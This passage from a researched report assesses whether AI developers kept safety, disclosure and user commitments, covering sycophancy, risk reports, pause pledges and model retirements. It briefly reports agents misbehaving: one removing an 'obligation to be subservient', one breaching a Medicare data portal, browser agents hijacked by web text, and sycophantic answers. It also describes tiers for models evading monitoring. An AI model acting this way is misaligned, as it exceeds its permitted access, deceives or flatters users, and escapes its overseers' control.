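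A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes all four steps. Staff watched how people used the update and read their feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

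OpenAI made this correction quickly and visibly. It had not promised to do so by any date, but it had published a standard for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI's checks before launch did not include a test for sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. In its early assessment, OpenAI said one likely cause of the problem was that the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company also used those ratings to judge the trial, so the flaw of being too eager to please would tend to improve the model's results.

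OpenAI then listed changes to its process, including these:

| Promise | Deadline | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Treat problems such as deception or personality as grounds to block a launch | None | Little, unless OpenAI discloses that it blocked one |
| Add tests for sycophancy to the checks before launch | None, though work had begun | Any test results that OpenAI publishes |
| Let volunteers try some updates early | None, and only "in some cases" | Whether OpenAI ever invites volunteers |
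| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | From then on | Release notes, compared with changes in the model |

The last promise is the easiest to test, though an outsider would first have to notice a change that OpenAI hadn't announced. The first promise matters most because it would have stopped the April release, but outsiders can't distinguish a launch that OpenAI blocked from one it never planned. The company also didn't promise to report later on whether it had made the changes. Although the withdrawal is well documented, most of the promised reforms can't be checked without further disclosure.

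### When an update should prompt new tests

In its safety framework, Google promises to re-evaluate its models when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories.

On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The scores come from different modes, so the gap may exaggerate how much the update added, but the update is still hard to describe as immaterial.

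When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that the model had passed further safety tests by Google. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

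Google may have re-tested the system, and if so, it may have kept its promise. When Deep Think came out, outsiders couldn't tell, because Google pointed them to evaluations of an older model.

### Anthropic's scheduled reports

A fixed schedule is a better trigger for re-examination than a judgment about which changes are material, since everyone can see when a deadline has passed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally, and describe any noteworthy departure from the safeguards in the previous report. This promise is unusually easy to test because it specifies what the company must publish and how often, and the published reports are the evidence.

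Anthropic has kept to the schedule so far. It issued the first report, *Risk Report* (2026), in February, and the second on August 14, less than six months after the policy took effect. Under the February terms, the third is due by mid-February 2027.

In its second report, Anthropic raised its severity ratings for two of the four kinds of risk covered, though neither above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend rose from "very low" to "low". The other increase concerned chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic runs filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build such a weapon, but it disclosed that they had been off for 133 million chats by contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats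 with its bioweapon filters off*.

In its first scheduled re-examination, the February report, Anthropic missed a gap that was already about nine months old. It corrected the record in the second and downgraded its February verdict. Readers learned of the gap about four months after it closed. The policy permits that delay, because Anthropic promised only to report such departures, generally in the next risk report.

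Anthropic had also promised in February to maintain protections that included these filters. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, but a gap that the company didn't know about is hard to count as an exemption. It seems fairest to call that promise partly kept. The promise to report departures worked, at least in this case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes initially doubting that the reports would be worthwhile, but now credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it could have kept to itself. As Mowshowitz notes, that praise assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst facts.

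Anthropic's risk reports are harder to compare because the company keeps changing the policy behind them. It issued four revisions between February and the August report, the last being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8. The contents pages of the August *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to the dates that reports cover. Readers who see the same rating in two reports have to check whether its meaning has changed.

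### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Each report also assesses the risk that AI will speed up AI research, which could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. According to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold refers to AI doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. A small difference in the speed-up, if it is close to twofold, can therefore determine whether the threshold is met.

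In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less sure in the private version. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

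METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence was accurate by Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out doubts that the company had written down elsewhere. Anthropic had promised that its risk reports would be direct and candid, and the August report fell short of that promise on the figure closest to a threshold.

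METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on company data and interviews from August 12 to October 29. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate describes the autumn, so it can't establish what was true in July. Readers also can't check much of it because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further and said that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI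 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

Outside reviewers have influenced the reports, though slowly. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, with an updated version that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text. Its two reviews of the August report came out about ten and twelve weeks after the report. The earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but didn't, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

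### The promise to pause

The policy that introduced the risk reports also removed Anthropic's best-known promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described that commitment.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
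| If safeguards can't keep the risk acceptable | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| If rivals carry on regardless | The promise still applies | No commitment to delay |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Specific lists of required controls | A published roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Regular risk reports | None | Every three to six months |

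Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. A single careless competitor close to the frontier would rule out both. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it didn't commit to doing so.

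Anthropic's main reason is that one developer can't control the overall risk. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and a responsible company would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

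The other reason concerns the thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, because finding them could force a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But two weeks before the change, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like.

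Critics think the pledge failed as soon as it looked expensive. Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, arguing that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that cut into returns. Karnofsky's account supports their case because it describes a company with a strong commercial reason to find that its own threshold had not been reached.

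In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

The honesty argument has some merit. A company that would abandon its pledge in a crisis does less harm by saying so early, while governments still have time to respond. But the old promise was useful because keeping it would have required sacrifice, and a commitment to slow down only when a company has no rivals or its rivals are equally careful requires much less. Anthropic was not the only developer to retreat. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised four leading developers for weakening pledges to pause.

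### Narrowing a promise by interpretation

A company can also keep the wording of a commitment but interpret it more narrowly than it appears to read. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads the company's framework as requiring safeguards at that rating against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

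Adler and other outside readers concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, its interpretation makes the safeguards depend on something the company can't reliably measure.

xAI began with a looser text and then tightened it. Its draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, but the version it published that August contained a numerical limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on a computer than when it only talks. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

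### When a revision is a breach

Whether a company that rewrites a duty has breached it depends mainly on timing. If the duty was already due and unmet, the new wording can't undo the breach.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days past the three-month limit in its policy. It then extended the limit to six months, perhaps sensibly, arguing that more time would produce better tests.

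By the same test, the promise rewritten in February 2026 counts as revised. Anthropic had determined two weeks earlier that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold, and METR's doubts about the August report concern models from July. But Anthropic made the February determination itself, and it described such judgments as more subjective than it would like. The public record shows no breach of the old promise, but outsiders can't rule one out.

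xAI's case looks more like a broken promise. The limit was a number, the model exceeded it, and xAI released the model without first changing the rule. If the company had always meant to exempt coding models, it could have written that into a framework it had published only a week before. OpenAI's case is harder to call because the two sides disagree about what the text required, and no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

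A revised policy can also conflict with a promise that the company cannot change alone. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, whose central promise is to hold back any model whose risks exceed the developer's own thresholds. That promise makes no exception for what rivals might do. If Anthropic released a model above its thresholds because a competitor had already done so, it could be following its new policy but breaking the Seoul promise. It could avoid this by raising its thresholds first, since the commitments let each company set its own.

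## Do developers publish what they find?

Developers publish more about a model on the day they release it than about how it affects people afterwards. At release, a company may publish the results of its safety tests, usually in a system card. After release, it can publish figures on who uses the model, for what, and with what effects. It can also report incidents, such as an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) entering a system without permission. A company may publish one of these kinds of information without publishing the others.

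### Test results at release

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Twelve had published tests of what their main model could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested the model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. The researchers suggest that companies worry that publishing a risk could help somebody sue them.

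Google was not among the four. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, it told TechCrunch that the model was an experimental release. The White House commitments set no deadline for such a report, so the delay is hard to call a breach. But people were already using the model during those weeks, even though Google called it experimental.

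OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). That explanation fits the White House promise poorly, because the standard in that promise is the best models of July 2023, not those of 2025. OpenAI might still argue that GPT-4.1 was not a "significant" release.

A month later, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of test results. It said it would update the page periodically but did not say how often.

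OpenAI made a more precise promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, but it promised only to decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can leave the report alone if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European Union's code of practice. When no update appears, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI considered one.

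### Agents built on tested models

A model's system card may reveal little about the products that companies build on the model. Researchers from several universities examined 30 leading agents for the AI Agent Index, using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from outside testing for 23, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

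Outside China, almost all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that builds on one of these models can cite the original developer's tests, but those tests may not cover everything the agent can access. Security researchers have shown that malicious text on a web page can make a browser agent carry out commands, and other attacks have extracted users' private data from connected services. Developers of browser agents also left the largest share of the index's safety-related fields blank, at 64%, compared with 43% for chat agents.

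Many of these companies never signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so leaving a field blank does not necessarily break a promise. It still leaves customers with little evidence about the product they are using.

### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy a California law that obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers four kinds of severe risk:

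- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

OpenAI defined three tiers for all of these except manipulation, where it called its approach "exploratory". A Tier 2 model for loss of control, for instance, can handle long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. At Tier 3, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control.

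In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two documents in much the same way before the complaint, when it announced the newer one.

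The wording also gives OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI wrote that it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and would publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch, but it did not write that every system card would state a tier. Forlini goes further than the text in describing the framework as promising a tier in every category.

For cyberattacks, the missing tier probably makes little difference. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published two days before the system card, that Astra had reached the "Critical" level under the Preparedness Framework. That framework defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Tier 3 in the newer framework describes almost the same ability, so a reader can infer the tier.

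Readers can't do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI did publish relevant evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where about fifty pages deal with questions such as whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or evades monitoring, and include tests by outside organisations. But the company didn't say which tier that evidence supports.

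OpenAI wrote in the framework that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Either it assigned Astra a tier for loss of control and kept it private, or it released the model without completing that review. It seems fairest to say that OpenAI partly kept its promise, since it published many details of its assessments but no tier for loss of control. Whether it also broke the law depends on how a court would read "details", and by early December 2026 there was no public ruling.

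OpenAI is also changing the scale it uses in its system cards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, so a "Critical" rating in a future system card may not mean what it meant for Astra.

### Data on use and effects

Companies disclose much less once a model is in use. Wan and colleagues asked five questions about usage, such as how much people use the model and in which countries, and companies averaged 25%. They averaged 29% on seven questions about impact, such as which products run on the model and how many users those products have. On seven questions about monitoring after release, including whether the company rewards reports of flaws and whether it discloses security incidents and misuse, they averaged 43%.

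| Company | Usage | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| AI21 Labs | 20% | 71% | 71% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Amazon | 20% | 0% | 57% |
| Midjourney | 20% | 29% | 0% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Mistral | 0% | 14% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

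None of the seven questions used for the impact scores is about harm, although one is about assessing the model's benefits. A company could therefore get full marks by listing its customers and describing how much the model had helped them.

Part of Writer's and IBM's lead in the usage scores may come from explaining what they didn't know. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses often don't know what those customers do with the model. The researchers gave credit to companies that admitted they lacked the information and named who had it.

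Among the largest developers, Anthropic published the most about usage, including an analysis of a million conversations with its chatbot. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had published significantly more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health, a subject that none of the 100 questions covers. An affected person would probably rather know about those effects than see a list of a developer's five largest business customers.

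The three companies with the highest overall scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. The researchers suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so want evidence before buying. Users of a free chatbot have much less bargaining power, and people harmed by someone else's use of it have none.

### Did companies become more secretive?

The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but much of that fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, altered 36 (often to make them stricter) and wrote 55 new ones. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged about 22 points.

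The researchers also gathered the evidence differently. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to prepare reports for six of the thirteen companies. Those six scored about half as much as the others, partly because a company writing its own report can include facts that were not already public.

The fall is smaller among companies scored in both editions. Seven of these nine companies lost points. For the eight whose scores in both years can be worked out from the paper, the average fell from 53 to 47. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other six lost an average of 15.5. Mistral lost 37 and Meta lost 29. The new questions still affect these comparisons.

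Better evidence comes from facts that companies disclosed in one edition and left out of the next.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | No provider named |
| OpenAI | How it detects misuse and when it suspends or bans users | A brief mention of refusing some image requests |
| AI21 Labs | The size of its training data, and the energy used in training | Neither |
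| Meta | Which kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 | No equivalent for Llama 4 |
| Amazon | It would tell customers about new versions and give them time to switch | No public policy on versions for its newer models |

Amazon's earlier statement promised business customers how it would act after releasing its Titan models. Amazon published no equivalent promise for the Nova models in the 2025 index. It may still warn customers in practice, and its cloud service labels each model with a stage in its life cycle. But a customer who moved from Titan to Nova could no longer rely on the published promise.

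Google cited trade secrets, the risk that attackers would tamper with its training data, and the difficulty of measuring some effects as reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's entry used the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage for 27 of the 100 questions. That reason is stronger for a model's design, which competitors could copy, than for a count of misuse incidents, which would help them much less.

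Some companies disclosed more when researchers asked. In the White House study, eleven of sixteen companies had shown no evidence of how they protected their model weights. Wan and colleagues found such evidence for eight of the thirteen they studied, partly because companies made new disclosures for the index. After seeing their draft scores, companies supplied corrections and further information that raised the average score by almost ten points.

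### What companies say they monitor

A company has to notice an incident before it can report it. The survey by Sidhu and colleagues shows what each of the eleven developers says it monitors. In the table, "vague" means the company made a general commitment without explaining how it works.

| Company | Monitors users | Monitors outputs | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Filters that block or change harmful output; security centres staffed around the clock |
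| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Yes | Reviews of past activity, with logs kept for the purpose |
| Cohere | Yes | Vague | Checks for unexpected patterns of use |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Automatic detection combined with human review |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Vague | Automatic and manual checks for breaches of its usage policy |
| Magic | Not mentioned | Vague | Checks for dangerous new abilities |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Vague | Mainly assessments made before release |
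| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | User feedback, and detection of attempts to get round safeguards |
| Nvidia | Not mentioned | Yes | Watermarks that help trace what a model produced |
| OpenAI | Yes | Vague | Monitoring to catch people who misuse its models |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Real-time alerts, and filters for requests about weapons of mass destruction |

About half of the companies described a dedicated system for responding to incidents. OpenAI mentioned a response plan without explaining how it operated.

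In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI gave more detail about how it handles incidents. It may learn of an incident from automatic monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, regulators or the press. It then investigates the cause and who was affected, and may write a review of the lessons "if needed". It promised to tell the authorities about incidents that the law requires it to report, but it didn't promise in that document to tell the public or the people harmed.

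### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI has since published more than the framework required. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing cases in which the company's models behave in ways it didn't intend. The company published six reports the same day, all on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. One concerned an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

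By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October article on four further incidents. This is strong evidence that AI companies sometimes publish unflattering findings. Few businesses volunteer that their product failed to follow instructions, but OpenAI did so repeatedly within a few weeks.

It was slower to publish than that burst of reports suggests. It published a case from the end of June on September 16, eleven weeks later, and one from the beginning of May on October 16, five and a half months later. Anthropic's four-month delay over its weapons filters was similar.

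Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because a company needs time to find out what happened and describing a weakness before fixing it could help an attacker. But that doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner of an affected system. Information Age reported in November that Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. A company could warn the people affected privately within days and publish the full account later.

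Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a rate from the 19 cases, because the company decides which incidents fit its disclosure rules and outsiders have no list of everything it found. Drug companies have less control over what the public hears, because the FDA's public database lists many of their unfinished studies.

The number is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that publishes no incidents would rank above OpenAI. The AI Agent Index found published security incidents or concerns for only five of the 30 agents. The developers of the other 25 may have had fewer problems, looked less carefully, or not published what they found.

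## Do developers answer the people affected?

AI developers have kept some promises to the people their systems affect, mostly promises to add or remove a product feature within a few weeks. They have done worse on promises that take longer, and very little is known about how they handle ordinary complaints. Nobody has counted these promises systematically, so the evidence consists of individual cases, mostly about OpenAI, which gets a lot of press attention.

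### Users who lost GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no transition period. Old GPT-4o conversations continued in GPT-5 when users reopened them.

Many users were upset, especially those who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role play or emotional support. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring the model back for paying subscribers. On August 12 he added, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

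OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on January 29, 2026, and removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that its newer models now had the warmth and creative support people had asked for. It also said it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use.

Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because it appears to be a share of all users, including those on the free version, and Altman had restored the model only for paying users.

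One argument for retiring GPT-4o quickly was that keeping it available longer might prolong harm, since OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But the company didn't give safety as a reason in its January announcement. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, had also pointed out in August that people who rely on a model for advice about their lives could be hurt by losing it without warning.

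Altman never said how long "plenty" was. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, offered a standard that same August when he compared the promised warning to the notice OpenAI gave enterprise customers and developers who use its API, the interface that connects other companies' software to its models. The table shows how much notice different groups received before losing GPT-4o.

| Who lost GPT-4o | Announced | Removed | Notice |
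|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, the first time | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| Developers using the chat version | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 13 weeks |
| ChatGPT subscribers, the second time | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| Developers using the original May 2024 version | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 6 months |
| Developers using the later versions | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 (planned) | 3 months |

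Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Ordinary subscribers lost access seven weeks earlier.

Developers need more time than subscribers because they have to test and sometimes rewrite their software. Even so, 15 days hardly seems like plenty of notice, since OpenAI had restored the model partly because users said they needed more time to switch. OpenAI partly kept its promise to subscribers, because it warned them but gave them far less notice than it gave developers, the group Turley had used as the comparison.

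### The notice promised to developers

Developers building on OpenAI's models didn't have a written guarantee of notice in August 2025 either. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed past and planned shutdowns but set no minimum notice. OpenAI's actual notice had ranged from three days, for its Codex models in March 2023, to a year.

By August 2026, OpenAI had added minimum notice periods to the page. It promised at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance required it to act sooner. It could retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI may not yet have added these minimums when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

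OpenAI has since given six months' notice for many models, including GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1. But on October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and their smaller "mini" versions. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that this was half the promised period and that OpenAI gave no reason.

Under the six-month rule, these models should stay available until April 14, 2027. OpenAI could still postpone the shutdown. Earlier in 2026, it postponed the shutdown of some voice models by about six weeks. If it shuts these models down on January 14 without a safety or compliance reason, it will have broken the promise.

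The shorter period matters to small businesses whose website tools or chatbots may use one of these models without the business owners knowing. OpenAI's suggested replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per unit of text. But according to Digital Matters, it reasons before answering by default, which can raise the total cost, slow the answers and break older software. Versions of the retiring models that customers have trained on their own data will stop working on the same day.

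In October a customer started a thread on OpenAI's community forum complaining that the shutdown came "without required notice". By mid-November the thread had about 200 views and no replies. OpenAI may have answered customers privately. Posting on the forum does seem to help sometimes. In another thread, a customer reported that OpenAI had emailed developers about the shutdown of some speech models but left it off the public list. That shutdown is now on the list, though the forum index doesn't show whether OpenAI added it because of the complaint.

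OpenAI has also changed the promise itself. In August 2026 the three-month minimum notice applied only to specialised variants. By November OpenAI had extended it to image generation models, which had apparently been covered by the six-month rule. OpenAI gave about six months' notice for older image models in June, but only three months' notice for gpt-image-2 on November 10. It isn't clear whether OpenAI changed the rule before or after the November announcement.

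### The tool promised to creators

On May 7, 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists, writers and other creators identify their work and keep it out of future training data. The company said it would be ready "by 2025" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*). Some creators objected immediately, including a musician who complained that an opt-out did nothing about the work OpenAI had already copied.

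The owner of a website could tell OpenAI's software not to collect its pages, but an illustrator couldn't do this for copies of a drawing on other people's sites. Media Manager was supposed to address this by recognising copyrighted text, images, audio and video wherever they came from.

By January 2025, OpenAI still hadn't released its promised opt-out system. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) treated the deadline as missed, but DesignRush noted that OpenAI's phrase "by 2025" could also mean by the end of that year.

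There was little sign that OpenAI was making progress on its opt-out tool. TechCrunch's report *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who said, "I don't think it was a priority," and couldn't remember anyone working on it. Someone outside the company who had worked with OpenAI said that discussions about the tool had been dormant for months. Fred von Lohmann, a member of the legal team who oversaw the project, had become a part-time consultant in October 2024.

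OpenAI's last reported update on Media Manager, its opt-out tool, was in August 2024, when a spokesperson said it was "still in development", according to *OpenAI's Media Manager Promise Falls Short as Photographers Left Without Opt-Out Tool*. Andrian Cyhan, a lawyer quoted in the article on why such a tool is hard to build, points out that YouTube and TikTok have struggled to identify copyrighted material on their own platforms, and that OpenAI would also have to deal with different laws in different countries. These difficulties could explain a delay, but OpenAI chose the date itself and doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it missed it.

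The later deadline passed in December 2025, and OpenAI appears never to have released or formally cancelled Media Manager, the opt-out tool it promised creators. This is a disappeared pledge, like the climate targets that companies stopped reporting to CDP.

### Protections for young users

OpenAI acted much faster after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. On September 2 the company promised parental controls within a month, and it introduced them on September 29.

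Parents could now link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI had promised all of this and delivered it on time. Anyone with two accounts could check that the controls existed.

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested the controls soon after they came out and got round them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. One journalist's test doesn't show how often teenagers do this, but it does show a basic weakness, which is that the controls depend on a teenager agreeing to link an account and continuing to use it.

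OpenAI has also tried to identify young users without relying on their parents. It says that by January 2026 it had introduced a system in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. The announcement gave no error rate. Parents would need to know how often the system mistakes teenagers for adults, and adult users would want to know how often it mistakes them for minors.

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. After several families sued it over harm to their children, the company promised on October 29, 2025, to end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit their daily chat time, starting at two hours. It removed the chats on schedule.

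That promise was stricter than OpenAI's because it removed the feature that families had complained about. But a child whom Character.AI mistakes for an adult can keep chatting. An independent test would have to measure how often that happens.

### When to call the police

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content. The company had considered alerting the police but decided that the account didn't meet its standard of a credible and imminent threat.

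OpenAI then promised the Canadian government that it would refer more cases to the police and set up a direct contact with them. It said it would have reported the account under its new rules.

Outsiders can't test this promise as they could a new feature, because OpenAI's decisions about whether to refer a case to the police are private. The police see only the cases it refers. The government can confirm that a contact exists, but nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI applies the new standard consistently.

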